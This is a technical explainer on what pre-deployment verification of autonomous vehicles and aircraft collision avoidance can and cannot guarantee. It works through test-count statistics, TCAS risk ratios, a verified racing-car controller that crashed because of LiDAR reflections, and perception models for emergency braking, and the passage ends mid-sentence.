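# Verification before deployment in automated driving and aircraft collision avoidance, and the rare failures it misses

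## What verification before deployment proves and what a probability of 0.99 leaves over

Engineers verify a self-driving car or a new airliner collision avoidance system offline, meaning before it enters service. They check the design against an exact definition of safe behaviour, using mathematical proof, exhaustive computation or a large number of simulated trials. Sometimes this shows that the system cannot behave unsafely, but often it gives a probability, such as 0.99, that it will behave safely. An authority, or in some industries the maker, then certifies the system for use, based on this result and other evidence. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) calls certification a legal assessment rather than a scientific one.

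A system can pass verification before deployment and still fail in use, even if nobody made a mistake. This can happen because engineers' checks have limits, and because a high probability of safety doesn't guarantee that a single journey will be safe.

### Runs, specifications and models

A run, or realization, is one actual course of events, such as one drive across town or one meeting of two aircraft. Runs of the same system differ because traffic, weather, sensor noise and people vary. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023) describes a system as a probability distribution over runs, where each run is a list of states (positions, speeds and so on) at successive moments. Each use of the system draws one run from that distribution.

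The specification defines which runs are safe and which are unsafe. It needs a measurable condition, such as "the car stays at least 0.3 m from each wall", because two people could watch the same drive and disagree about whether "the car drives carefully". This distance limit also gives a margin. A car that never came closer than 0.35 m to a wall met the specification by 5 cm.

All the results that offline verification computes are about a model of the real system. The model typically contains equations of motion, a description of sensor errors, and assumptions about what other road users or aircraft will do.

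### What each kind of verdict means

In theorem proving, an engineer uses a proof program to derive the specification step by step from the model's equations. Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the model can enter and checks that the set contains no unsafe state. The set usually also includes some states the model cannot enter, so an overlap with the unsafe states may be a false alarm, but if there is no overlap, the model cannot reach an unsafe state. Ordinary model checking explores all the behaviours of a model described as a system of states and transitions. A positive verdict from any of these methods means that no run of the model violates the specification, rather than that violations are improbable.

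A proof about a model guarantees safety in the real world only if the model's assumptions hold there. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues, 2016) applies a model checker to a delivery robot that meets an obstacle coming the other way in its lane. The robot starts to brake when the gap shrinks to the sum of its own braking distance, the distance the obstacle could cover in the meantime at its assumed top speed, and a small buffer. If the assumed top speed is at least the true one, the robot always stops in time. In the paper's example, the robot assumes a top speed of 0.2 and the obstacle's true top speed at design time is 0.15, so the proof holds. When the robot later enters an environment where the true top speed is 0.25, it brakes too late, although the proof contains no error and the robot's program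 has not changed.

Probabilistic model checking computes the probability that a run of a model meets the specification, when the model contains chances as well as rules. Suppose a car brakes for a pedestrian if its camera detects the pedestrian in at least one of two looks, and the model puts the chance of a miss at 0.1 per look. The chance of missing twice is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the computed probability of braking is 0.99. The multiplication is valid only if the two misses are independent. If fog caused the first miss, it will probably cause the second as well. In the extreme case, where the second look always misses when the first does, the true probability is 0.9.

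Statistical model checking replaces the calculation with sampling. The engineer draws runs at random, from a simulator or from the system itself, counts how many meet the specification, and infers a bound on the share of all runs that do. This works on systems far too complicated for proof, such as those containing large neural networks. The survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) contrasts exhaustive methods, which check all possible behaviours, with statistical methods, which check all but a fraction δ of them. If δ is 0.01, the engineer can conclude that at least 99% of runs are safe, with a stated chance that the sample was misleading.

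### The argument from 0.99

Lindemann and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on offline verification alone. First, the model may not capture the system well enough, as with the robot and its fast obstacle. Second, the verification takes place before the run. A system certified as safe with probability 0.99 may still produce an unsafe run while somebody is using it, and this would not contradict the certificate, which leaves a 0.01 probability of unsafe runs.

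They illustrate the point with ten runs of a simple simulated system that has to stay within a certain range between time 150 and time 250. The probability of success calculated offline is 0.5, which is correct but nearly useless for judging a particular run. It averages over all the runs that could occur, most of which become irrelevant once a run is under way. By time 100, a trained predictor that has seen the run so far can forecast its outcome much more confidently, and they go on to build monitors that use such forecasts.

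The figure of 0.99 is their illustration and not a threshold that regulators use. In civil aviation the usual requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion flight hours. A little arithmetic shows why 0.99 would be hopeless for anything in daily use. If each run is unsafe with probability p, independently of the others, then all of n runs are safe with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and at least one is unsafe with probability

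1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each trip independently has a 0.01 probability of being unsafe, the probability of at least one unsafe trip in 100 is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A commuter who drives to work and back would make 100 trips in ten working weeks. A fleet that makes 100,000 trips would have about 1,000 unsafe ones on average.

### How many clean runs support 0.99

The same formula, read backwards, gives the amount of testing that a claim needs. Suppose the engineer observes n independent runs and none fails. If the true probability of safety were only 0.99, a clean record of that length would occur with probability 0.99ⁿ, and if the system were worse than that, with a smaller probability still. To claim at least 0.99 with 95% confidence, the engineer needs a record that so poor a system would produce at most 5% of the time:

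0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

Showing with 95% confidence that a system succeeds with a probability of at least 0.99 takes 299 independent runs without a failure. An engineer who wants to allow for one failure needs to plan 473 runs from the start.

People often confuse the two numbers in this calculation. The 0.99 is the share of the system's runs that are safe, while the 95% is how often an engineer who tests this way gets a correct bound. The table gives the number of failure-free runs needed for several combinations of the two.

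| Probability of safety per run | Runs for 95% confidence | Runs for 99% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 29 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.999999999 | about 3.0 billion | about 4.6 billion |

Raising confidence from 95% to 99% requires about 50% more test runs, whereas each further nine in the safety probability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, requires ten times as many. A report that a system is "99% safe with 99.9% confidence" means that engineers can be very sure it fails no more than once in a hundred runs, but it could still fail that often.

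The 2024 survey by Lindemann and colleagues contains a subtler version of the same distinction. Conformal prediction, a method of using past results to bound a new result on comparable data, can deliver a 0.99 guarantee from only 99 runs. If a tester records how close the car came to a wall in each of 99 runs, the hundredth run is as likely as any of the others to be the worst of the hundred, so the chance that it comes closer than the smallest recorded distance is 1 in 100. But this chance is an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the tester might have collected. For a given set the true figure may be better or worse, and the formula in the survey implies that only about 63% of such sets give a smallest distance that will hold for at least 99% of future runs. Raising that 63% to 95% takes 299 runs, the number in the table.

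A test without a failure does not justify reporting a failure rate of zero, although dividing failures by trials gives that result. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a common alternative, which starts by treating every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible and then updates on the data. After n runs without a failure, the estimate is 1/(n + 2), or about 0.3% for 299 runs.

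### One average, two kinds of danger

Two cars can both be correctly certified at 0.99 and still fail in different circumstances. The first has the same 1% risk of failure on every trip. The second fails only when a low sun shines on a wet road, but it always fails then, and those conditions occur on 1% of trips. Over 100,000 trips, a fleet of either car would have about 1,000 failures. A test of 299 randomly chosen trips that records only pass or fail cannot distinguish the two cars.

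The two cars are quite different for their passengers. A passenger in the first car faces the same 1% chance of failure on every trip and can reduce the risk only by travelling less. In the second car, each trip is either certain to succeed or certain to fail, depending on the conditions, so 0.99 does not describe the risk of any particular trip. Most of the fleet's failures may fall on a few people, such as those whose route home runs west over a hill in a rainy town. The 63% calculated above assumed independent runs, so it does not apply to the second car, where 100 trips by one person might include no failures or dozens. If the owner moves the second car to a city where wet roads and low sun coincide on 5% of trips, its probability of a safe trip drops to 0.95 with no change to the car, while the first car's would stay at 0.99.

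Real systems lie somewhere between the two, but there is good reason to think that software is closer to the second. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA observed that software does not wear out; its faults are there from the beginning, and for a given input and internal state it produces either a right answer or a wrong one. The randomness comes from the world that supplies the inputs, so a failure probability for software largely measures how often the program receives inputs it handles badly.

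More recent work on automated vehicles assumes from the start that the probability of failure depends on conditions. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for estimating the performance of machine-learning components, replaces the single overall failure probability with separate ones for different situations. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider what a car's failure-free winter driving proves about the summer. In their numerical example, difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. Even so, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios provide only as much evidence about summer as about 120 failure-free summer ones. Since evidence loses this much weight even when the new season appears easier, an assessor should be wary of applying it to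 a harder one.

It is also doubtful that the trials are independent. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, analyse a monitor that repeatedly decides during a drive whether to allow the car's planned movement or to intervene. Successive decisions concern nearly the same scene, so treating them as independent trials is, in their words, "only approximate, at best". Fifty thousand decisions may therefore provide much less evidence than fifty thousand independent trials would. They also show that when a log records failures without distinguishing needless interventions from missed dangers, even an assessor who is trying to be conservative can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

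### Certifying by an average: the risk ratio

Aviation has a well-established measure of this averaging sort. A near mid-air collision, or NMAC, is an event in which two aircraft come within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, put the chance that an NMAC is an actual collision at below one in ten. Analysts count NMACs because a simulation can then treat each aircraft as a point and ignore its shape. The risk ratio of a collision avoidance system is

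P(NMAC with the system) / P(NMAC without it).

A ratio of 0.05 means that the system leaves 5% of the original risk. Because the ratio is a relative measure, calculating the chance of an NMAC on a flight also requires knowing how often aircraft encounter each other and how dangerous those encounters would be without the system.

*Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, 2009) evaluates TCAS, the system that airliners carry to detect nearby aircraft and instruct pilots to climb, descend or hold their rate. The study used 500,000 simulated encounters drawn from a statistical model of American air traffic. Without TCAS, about 0.3% of encounters ended in a near mid-air collision (NMAC). With version 7.0 on both aircraft and both crews following its instructions, the risk ratio, which is the NMAC rate with TCAS divided by the rate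 without it, was 1.61%. When one crew ignored its instructions, the ratio rose to 9.85%, about six times as high. Against an aircraft without TCAS, the ratio was 12.46% overall. It was 10.81% if that aircraft was flying level and 16.10% if it was climbing or descending, because a changing altitude is harder for TCAS to track.

These estimates of TCAS's safety depend on the mix of encounters in the traffic model. An earlier analysis used a European model, in which more aircraft climb and descend. For the same version of the logic, it gave 2.0% when both crews responded and 23.1% when one did not.

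Espindle and colleagues also split the remaining risk into unresolved NMACs, which would have happened with or without TCAS, and induced NMACs, which happen only when a TCAS instruction turns a harmless encounter into a dangerous one. When both crews respond, the 1.61% consists of 1.30% unresolved and 0.31% induced. When one crew does not respond, the induced part is 4.49%, nearly half of the total. TCAS removes far more danger than it adds in all these cases, so an authority deciding whether to fit it plainly should. But the people in an induced NMAC would have been safer without TCAS, and even a very low overall ratio does not rule out being one of them.

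### One failure in a billion hours

Safety-critical systems have to do much better than 0.99, and the last row of the table suggests how hard this is to demonstrate. Two papers from 1993 argued this in detail, and both concluded that testing cannot demonstrate the levels of reliability required in aviation.

Butler and Finelli considered a requirement of at most one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just met it would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before failing. Testing 10,000 units at once would reduce the expected wait for the first failure to 114 years, and one failure would be very weak statistical evidence. Butler and Finelli also considered extrapolating from debugging data instead of testing the final version. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 as its programmers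 removed six bugs. Flight software that reads ten inputs a second would need a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input to meet the requirement. If the fitted trend continued, the program would reach that level after 23 repairs, but finding the twenty-third bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing at normal speed.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking how much a clean record should raise one's expectations. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) showed that an observer with no prior opinion, who has seen t₀ hours without failure, should give a probability of t₀ / (t₀ + t) to a further t hours without failure. After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of another billion is about one in a million. Strong prior beliefs would improve these odds, but an observer who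 expects a million hours of safe operation after a 1,000-hour test must have more or less expected it before the test.

They found every candidate justification for such beliefs too weak. A good development method with a short record of success supports only a modest expectation about the next product. Building several versions of a program and letting them vote helps less than hoped, because hard inputs tend to make all the versions fail together, much as fog makes both looks of the camera fail. Proof comes closest, but it applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match reality. This possible mismatch is the first of the limits that Lindemann and colleagues named thirty years later.

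Cheap computing has since weakened part of the case. Estimating an NMAC probability of 10⁻⁹ by plain simulation takes billions of encounters, according to Katz and colleagues, but analysts can now oversample the dangerous ones and correct for this afterwards, as the Lincoln Laboratory study did. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, their review of the argument after twenty years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted that very extensive simulated testing had become feasible. The remaining doubt is whether the test set-up, and the program that judges each outcome, can be trusted. They said they had never set a numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. They also complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. A billion simulated encounters are strong evidence about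 how a system performs in the simulator. For road vehicles, the evidence comes from miles driven, and measuring the rate of the rarest crashes before deployment would take an impractical number of miles.

### The reply that nobody promised zero risk

An engineer or a regulator may fairly object that nobody claims verification removes all risk, and that certification openly accepts some. The standards for automated driving that Salako and Muhammad review aim to avoid "unreasonable risk", not all risk. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) starts from the premise that no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions. Even the billion-hour requirement leaves some risk. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each meeting it exactly, would have about a 10% chance of at least one failure of the kind it limits in 30 years,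 and they consider it a reasonable requirement.

The reply is correct. A single accident does not show that a certificate was wrong, because one unsafe run is compatible with a probability of 0.99, or a much higher one. But the reply depends on the accepted risk being the actual risk. If the model left out the fast obstacle or the fog, then the certified number is false, and accepting it was not an informed choice. The reply also does not help the passenger of the second car on the westward hill, unless whoever certified the car also stated the conditions in which it fails. The National Research Council asks for something similar when it insists that a claim of dependability be explicit.

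Software poses a further difficulty because the accepted number may not rest on any measurement. The billion-hour requirement for airliners, as Littlewood and Strigini quoted it in 1993, excluded software faults. Looking back in 2011, they summed up the approach of the avionics software standard of the time by saying that authorities required a very low failure probability, recognised that nobody could prove it in practice, and therefore certified software by some other, insufficient method. Some readers called this paraphrase a caricature. Littlewood and Strigini thought a system that depends on such software could be deployed with only limited confidence that it meets its safety requirement, or not deployed at all. Some systems could instead be given a less demanding requirement, at least early in their service, which would rightly be a social and political decision about acceptable risk.

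## A racing car with a verified controller in a real hallway

The delivery robot that braked too late was hypothetical, but Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) at the University of Pennsylvania measured the same kind of mismatch on a real vehicle. In *Case Study*, they trained neural networks to steer a small racing car around a corner and proved for most of them that the car would keep its distance from the walls. They then let the networks drive in a real hallway of the same dimensions. About 10% of the runs ended in a crash with most of the hallway's reflective surfaces covered, compared with 40% with the surfaces uncovered. In the uncovered hallway, one network that had passed verification crashed every time.

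### The car and the model of it

The F1/10 is a one-tenth-scale car built for autonomous racing. It can reach 40 mph, but the study fixed the throttle at a much lower speed and left only the steering to the network. Ivanov and colleagues described the motion with a bicycle model, which treats each pair of wheels as a single wheel. It tracks the car's position (x, y), speed v and heading θ:

dx/dt = v cos θ

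dy/dt = v sin θ

dv/dt = 1.633 × (0.2 × (16 − 4) − v)

dθ/dt = v tan δ / 0.45

Here δ is the steering angle, 16 is the throttle setting, 0.45 m is the distance between the axles, and the other constants come from measurements of the car. The speed settles at 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 m/s, where the third line equals zero. At that speed, with the steering at its limit of 15 degrees, the car turns about 82 degrees per second, so a right-angled corner takes just over a second. The network outputs a new steering angle ten times a second, or once every 24 cm. The model leaves out sideways slip, which is small at low speeds.

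The network's only input comes from a laser range finder, or LiDAR, which measures how far each ray travels before hitting something. A full scan has 1,081 rays, a quarter of a degree apart. If a wall is at distance d and a ray leaves at an angle φ from the perpendicular to that wall, the model gives the reading as d / cos φ, up to a maximum of 5 m. A reading of 5 m means nothing is in the way. The formula has no error term, and it assumes every ray that reaches a wall comes back.

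Even this simple formula is awkward to analyse. Suppose a wall is 0.75 m away. Turning the car by one degree changes the reading of a ray aimed straight at the wall by a tenth of a millimetre. A ray at 80 degrees from the perpendicular reads 4.32 m, and one more degree adds 47 cm. A small uncertainty about the car's heading therefore produces a large uncertainty in the network's input.

The group trained the networks in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to collect more reward. A network earned 10 points for every step without a crash and lost 100 for a crash. On the straight it also lost points for sharp steering, partly because smooth controllers are easier to verify. Twelve of the networks used 21 of the 1,081 rays. Six of these were trained with an algorithm called DDPG and six with TD3, a later variant meant to train more stably.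 Each had two hidden layers of 64 or 128 neurons.

### From a network to a proof

Reachability tools work on differential equations, and a neural network is not one. Verisig, the tool that Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, had introduced, gets around this by rewriting the network. A neuron in these controllers adds up its weighted inputs to get a number a, and outputs tanh(a), an S-shaped function of a. Now consider the function g(t) = tanh(at). It starts at 0 when t = 0, it obeys the equation

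dg/dt = a(1 − g²),

and at t = 1 it equals tanh(a). Solving this equation over one unit of artificial time gives exactly the neuron's output. The 2018 paper mainly uses the sigmoid, another S-shaped function, for which the same trick works.

Verisig turns the whole network into a hybrid system, meaning a set of differential equations and rules for switching between groups of them, called modes. A network of L layers with N neurons each needs L + 1 modes and 2N variables. Verisig combines this system with the equations for the car and the LiDAR, so that the closed loop is one large hybrid system. It then passes the result to Flow\*, a reachability tool that describes the reachable set at each moment by polynomials, with an interval added to cover the approximation error.

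The car starts anywhere in a 20 cm range across the middle of the hallway and drives for 7 seconds, long enough to reach top speed, take the corner and get about halfway down the next hallway. It makes 70 steering decisions in that time. The specification is that the car never comes within 0.3 m of a wall.

The approximation error grows during the computation, and it grows faster when the starting range is wide. The group therefore split the 20 cm starting range into 40 pieces of 0.5 cm and verified each one separately, using pieces of 0.2 cm and then 0.1 cm where verification failed. Near a corner, the car's position may be uncertain enough that a ray might hit either of two walls. The tool then has to follow both possibilities, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of rays.

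Verifying 7 seconds of driving with one of the larger DDPG networks took about 466 hours of computing, split into 100 pieces that averaged 16,758 seconds each. Typically, about a tenth of the computing time went on the network and the rest on the car and its sensor. With 41 rays, Verisig finished 98 of the 100 pieces for one of the smaller networks, and the group stopped the other two after 24 hours. Verisig did not finish a larger 41-ray network or either of the two 61-ray networks. The practical limit was about 40 rays out of 1,081.

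Verisig verified ten of the twelve 21-ray controllers and did not finish verifying the other two. The computed sets also contain states the car cannot reach, so an unfinished verification is not evidence that a controller is unsafe.

### Ten runs per controller

Ivanov and colleagues then drove the real car with each of the twelve controllers, ten times with most reflective surfaces covered and ten times with the hallway as it was. The controllers used only 21 rays on the real car, the same number as in the proof.

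| Training | Neurons per layer | No. | Verification | Safe runs, covered | Safe runs, uncovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DDPG | 64 | 1 | verified | 9/10 | 0/10 |
| DDPG | 64 | 2 | verified | 9/10 | 2/10 |
| DDPG | 64 | 3 | unfinished | 10/10 | 8/10 |
| DDPG | 128 | 1 | verified | 10/10 | 8/10 |
| DDPG | 128 | 2 | verified | 7/10 | 4/10 |
| DDPG | 128 | 3 | unfinished | 9/10 | 0/10 |
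| TD3 | 64 | 1 | verified | 8/10 | 9/10 |
| TD3 | 64 | 2 | verified | 10/10 | 9/10 |
| TD3 | 64 | 3 | verified | 10/10 | 9/10 |
| TD3 | 128 | 1 | verified | 9/10 | 9/10 |
| TD3 | 128 | 2 | verified | 9/10 | 5/10 |
| TD3 | 128 | 3 | verified | 9/10 | 9/10 |

The ten verified controllers were safe in 90 of 100 runs with the surfaces covered and in 64 of 100 with them uncovered. The two unverified controllers were safe in 19 of 20 runs with the surfaces covered and in 8 of 20 with them uncovered.

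These totals differ between versions of the study, though not enough to change the overall picture much. In the preprint, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, reported seven controllers verified, four unfinished and one lost when the software crashed. By that count, the verified controllers were safe in 64 of 70 covered runs and 47 of 70 uncovered ones, and the other five in 45 of 50 and 29 of 50. The second TD3 controller with 128 neurons per layer has 5 safe uncovered runs in the published table but 9 in the preprint. Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, reused the recorded runs and list 90% for this controller, so 9 may be the right figure. The published total for verified controllers would then be 68 of 100 uncovered runs.

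In the uncovered runs, verified controllers were safe 64% of the time and unverified ones 40%, but the six TD3 controllers, all of which passed verification, account for the whole difference. Among the DDPG controllers, the verified ones were safe in 14 of 40 uncovered runs (35%) and the unverified ones in 8 of 20 (40%). With so few controllers this is weak evidence, but the training algorithm predicted performance in the real hallway, and the verification result did not once the algorithm was taken into account.

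Ivanov and colleagues suggest that a controller might do worse in reality if verifying it requires cutting its starting range into smaller pieces, because it is more sensitive to its inputs. The seven controllers verified with 0.5 cm pieces were safe in 52 of 70 uncovered runs, against 12 of 30 for the three that needed 0.2 cm pieces. But six of the seven were again TD3 controllers, and the seventh, trained with DDPG, was safe in only 2 of 10 runs.

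The real runs also had to meet an easier standard than the proof. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall, but the specification required it to stay at least 0.3 m away, so some runs listed as safe may have violated the specification.

### A reflected ray reads as open space

Metal and other shiny surfaces can deflect a laser ray so that it never returns to the sensor. The LiDAR then gives its maximum reading, the same as when nothing is there. A ray pointing at a wall less than a metre away can read 5 m, and several such rays near a corner look like a gap in the wall. In the model that Verisig checked, a ray aimed at a nearby wall always measures the distance to it, so no modelled run contains a false gap.

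There is good evidence that this caused most of the crashes. Covering the surfaces changed little else about the hallway, and it raised the share of safe runs across all twelve controllers from 60% to 91%. The group also reproduced the effect in simulation. When they removed five randomly chosen rays around the turn, four controllers that had passed verification were safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of simulated runs. In the uncovered hallway, the same four had been safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 out of ten runs, so they ranked in the same order except that the last two tied.

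The causes of the crashes in the covered hallway are less clear. Ivanov and colleagues attribute them to LiDAR faults that they could not eliminate, and show a faulty scan from one crash. Ordinary measurement error may also have contributed. While the car stood still, more than 90% of the unreflected rays were within 5 cm of the model's prediction. This is close for a simple formula, but the proof assumed an exact match.

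Verisig's verdict was a proof. Unlike a probabilistic certificate, it left no room for occasional failures, so even one crash from the verified range of starting positions shows that the real system was outside the model. There were too many crashes even for a weaker claim that each run was safe with probability 0.99. If that had been true and the runs were independent, the chance of ten or more crashes in the 100 runs of verified controllers that the proofs covered would have been about 1 in 13 million.

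The proofs were correct, and the group never claimed that they covered reflective walls. Measuring the gap between simulation and reality was one of the study's stated aims. One remedy would be to add the missing rays to the model before verifying. But the simulated crashes with five missing rays are counterexamples, so an exhaustive check of a model with such faults would have had to reject all four controllers. That result would have been more useful than the proofs, because it would have come before the real car crashed. The group would still have needed a controller that could pass, and they were unable to train one. Adding measurement noise and varying the starting conditions during training did not help enough, probably because a reflected ray differs so much from a normal one.

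### Putting the faults into the model

Several later projects on the same car have tried to model its sensor more realistically. In *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) replaced exhaustive proof with sampling. They trained six new controllers and simulated each one 50,000 times with each of three LiDAR models. The first model was the ideal sensor with a little noise. The second dropped five random rays for the whole run. The third was a generative adversarial network (GAN), a network that learns to imitate data, trained on the recordings from the real hallway.

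For each run they recorded the car's margin over the required distance from the walls, which was negative if the car came too close, and then estimated the margin that only the worst tenth of runs would fall below. With the ideal sensor, this margin was between 4 and 9 cm for all six controllers. With dropped rays, all six fell short of the required distance by 3 to 16 cm, and with the GAN by 5 to 12 cm. Choosing the controller with the largest margin on the ideal sensor would have meant choosing the one with the largest shortfall on the GAN.

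The two fault models differ in realism. Cleaveland and colleagues compared the steering commands that each LiDAR model produced on the straight with those from real readings. The GAN came closest for all six controllers. The model with five dropped rays was about as far off as the ideal sensor, although it led to much more dangerous runs. A crude fault model can therefore expose a weakness in a controller without reliably estimating how often that weakness will matter.

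Waite and colleagues returned to verification. Using recordings of 115 real runs, they trained a network to predict which rays would be reflected at a given position, and set those rays to the maximum reading. They then simulated four of the controllers from 2020 with this noise model. With the version of the model they later verified, the controllers were safe in 88%, 92%, 98% and 29% of simulated runs, compared with 80%, 90%, 90% and 0% in the real hallway. These results are much closer to reality than those of the original model, in which the two of these controllers that had passed verification could not crash at all. The new model is still too optimistic, especially about the worst controller. The resulting steering commands were close to the real ones on average, but at worst they were wrong by the full range of 30 degrees. The comparison may also overstate the model's accuracy, because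 the group had so little data that they trained it on all 115 runs and had none left for a separate test.

Waite and colleagues next added a "denoiser", a network that tries to restore the reflected rays before the scan reaches the controller, and verified the combination over the same 20 cm range of starting positions. They split the proof into 8,236 pieces that took an average of about three hours each, or 2.8 years of processor time in total. This proof improves considerably on the 2020 one because it includes the fault that had caused the crashes. But it covers reflections only where the learned noise model puts them, and they left a test on the real car to future work.

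Verification has become faster but still does not cover a full scan. *Verisig 2.0* (2021), by Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, cut the time for an F1/10 benchmark from 52,021 seconds to 3,411, still with 21 rays. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) also uses 21 rays, and simplifies the car's motion to steps on a grid. Meanwhile, racing controllers now use the whole scan. *Efficient Real-World Autonomous Racing via Attenuated Residual Policy Optimization* (2026) trains a controller in simulation on all 1,081 rays, for use on a real car without further training. Its simulated sensor errors are Gaussian, so most are small, whereas a reflection can add several metres to a reading.

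Another response is to accept that the sensor will sometimes fail and to watch for trouble during the run. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) simulated one of the 2020 controllers with five LiDAR rays removed and tested a monitor that predicts whether the car is about to come within 0.3 m of a wall. The monitor predicted 56% of these violations. After they retrained its predictor on data from the faulty conditions, it predicted 94%, but it also raised more false alarms. The monitor was given the car's exact position and an exact map, information that a real car with a faulty LiDAR would not have.

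The most recent proof for this type of car combines reachability analysis with a statistical bound on sensor error. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) simulated 4,000 runs of a car that estimates its position relative to a reference path from 21 rays. The estimates were worst near the corner, so they divided the hallway into regions and used conformal prediction to bound the error in each one. They set the bounds to hold throughout a run with at least 95% probability, and the bounds held in about 97% of 2,000 test runs. With these bounds, Verisig showed that the car stays about 21 cm from the walls over 5 seconds, which would not have satisfied the 30 cm specification of 2020.

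Unlike the original guarantee, this one allows a failure probability of up to 5% per run. It represents the sensor more realistically than a model that treats every reading as exact. But the 95% figure is based on sensor errors from a simulator, not from a real hallway.

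## Emergency braking that depends on a camera

The racing car's LiDAR measured distances, so its designers could at least write a formula for each ray's expected reading. Nobody has such a formula for a camera, because the image of an obstacle 30 m ahead depends on the weather, the light, the obstacle's appearance and everything else on the road. Automatic emergency braking is a good case for studying this problem because the rest of the system is simple. As a car approaches a stationary obstacle, a few lines of arithmetic determine how hard it brakes, provided a neural network has recognised the obstacle in the camera image.

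### The braking controller

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, analyse a controller based on a 2011 braking algorithm for commercial vehicles. At each time step it takes the distance d to the obstacle and the car's speed v, and calculates the time to collision, which is how long the car would take to reach the obstacle at its current speed:

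TTC = d / v

It also calculates the distance the car needs in order to stop:

d_br = v T_s + u v² / (2 a_max)

Here T_s is the system's response delay, which the study treats as negligible, u is a friction coefficient, set to 1, and a_max is the car's maximum deceleration. The warning index then compares the distance to spare with the distance the car covers while an average driver reacts:

WI = (d − d_br) / (v T_h)

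The reaction time T_h is 2 seconds. When the index is 1, a driver who brakes fully after this delay will just stop in time. At 0, only immediate full braking will stop the car in time, and below 0 even that is too late.

The car does not brake if both numbers are above their fixed thresholds. If only one is at or below its threshold, the car brakes lightly, and if both are, it brakes as hard as it can.

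Suppose the maximum deceleration is 8 m/s² and the thresholds are 2 seconds for the time to collision and 0.5 for the warning index. A car travelling at 20 m/s needs 25 m to stop. When it is 50 m from the obstacle, the time to collision is 2.5 seconds and the warning index is 0.625, so it does not brake. If it kept its speed, light braking would start at 45 m and full braking at 40 m. The specification requires the car to stay more than 5 m from the obstacle, so full braking has to start before the car is 30 m away. At 20 m/s, the car travels from 40 m to 30 m in half a second.

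The controller has no memory, so the car brakes only at the steps when the network detects the obstacle. If the network detects it at only half of the steps, the average deceleration under full braking falls to about 4 m/s² and the stopping distance doubles to about 50 m.

### An early proof with exact distances

The first proofs about learned braking did not include the camera. In *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019) trained a small network by reinforcement learning to stop a car in CARLA, a driving simulator. The network received the distance and speed and chose a braking force. They then computed which states the car could reach, using linear equations of motion that closely matched the simulator.

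The main advance was a better way to represent sets of states, called star sets. A star set records which braking force goes with which distance and speed. Older methods lost this connection, so their sets included impossible combinations, such as the highest speed with a braking force that the network outputs only at the lowest speed. Those sets were too large to be useful after two time steps, whereas the star sets stayed accurate for 50.

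Tran and colleagues required that, at every moment, full braking could still prevent a collision. For each 10 m band of starting distances, they raised the starting speed until the proof failed. The highest speed they could verify was 4 m/s for a start 10 to 20 m away, 10 m/s for 40 to 50 m, and 26 m/s for 90 to 100 m. They estimate that full braking stops the car within v²/25 metres, so it could stop from about 31 m/s in 40 m. The proofs therefore cover much lower speeds than the brakes could handle. They also cover only the first 3.3 seconds, although in one simulated run the car took 8.5 seconds to stop.

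The analysis modeled perception only as a 100 m range. Within that range, the controller always received the exact distance, and the network never missed the obstacle or reported one that wasn't there. This was a reasonable first step because verifying the controller alone was already difficult, but it left out the component most likely to fail.

### Replacing the camera with a probability

Cleaveland and colleagues add perception back to the analysis without modelling images. They treat the camera and detection network as a single unit that either reports an obstacle or does not, and estimate the probability of a report at each distance. The system can then be described by distances, speeds and a random detection result at each step, drawn with the estimated probability, which a probabilistic model checker can analyse. The size of the network does not matter because the analysis does not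 use its internal structure.

To test the method where they knew the right answer, they first used an artificial detector. Its probability of detecting an obstacle at a distance of x metres is

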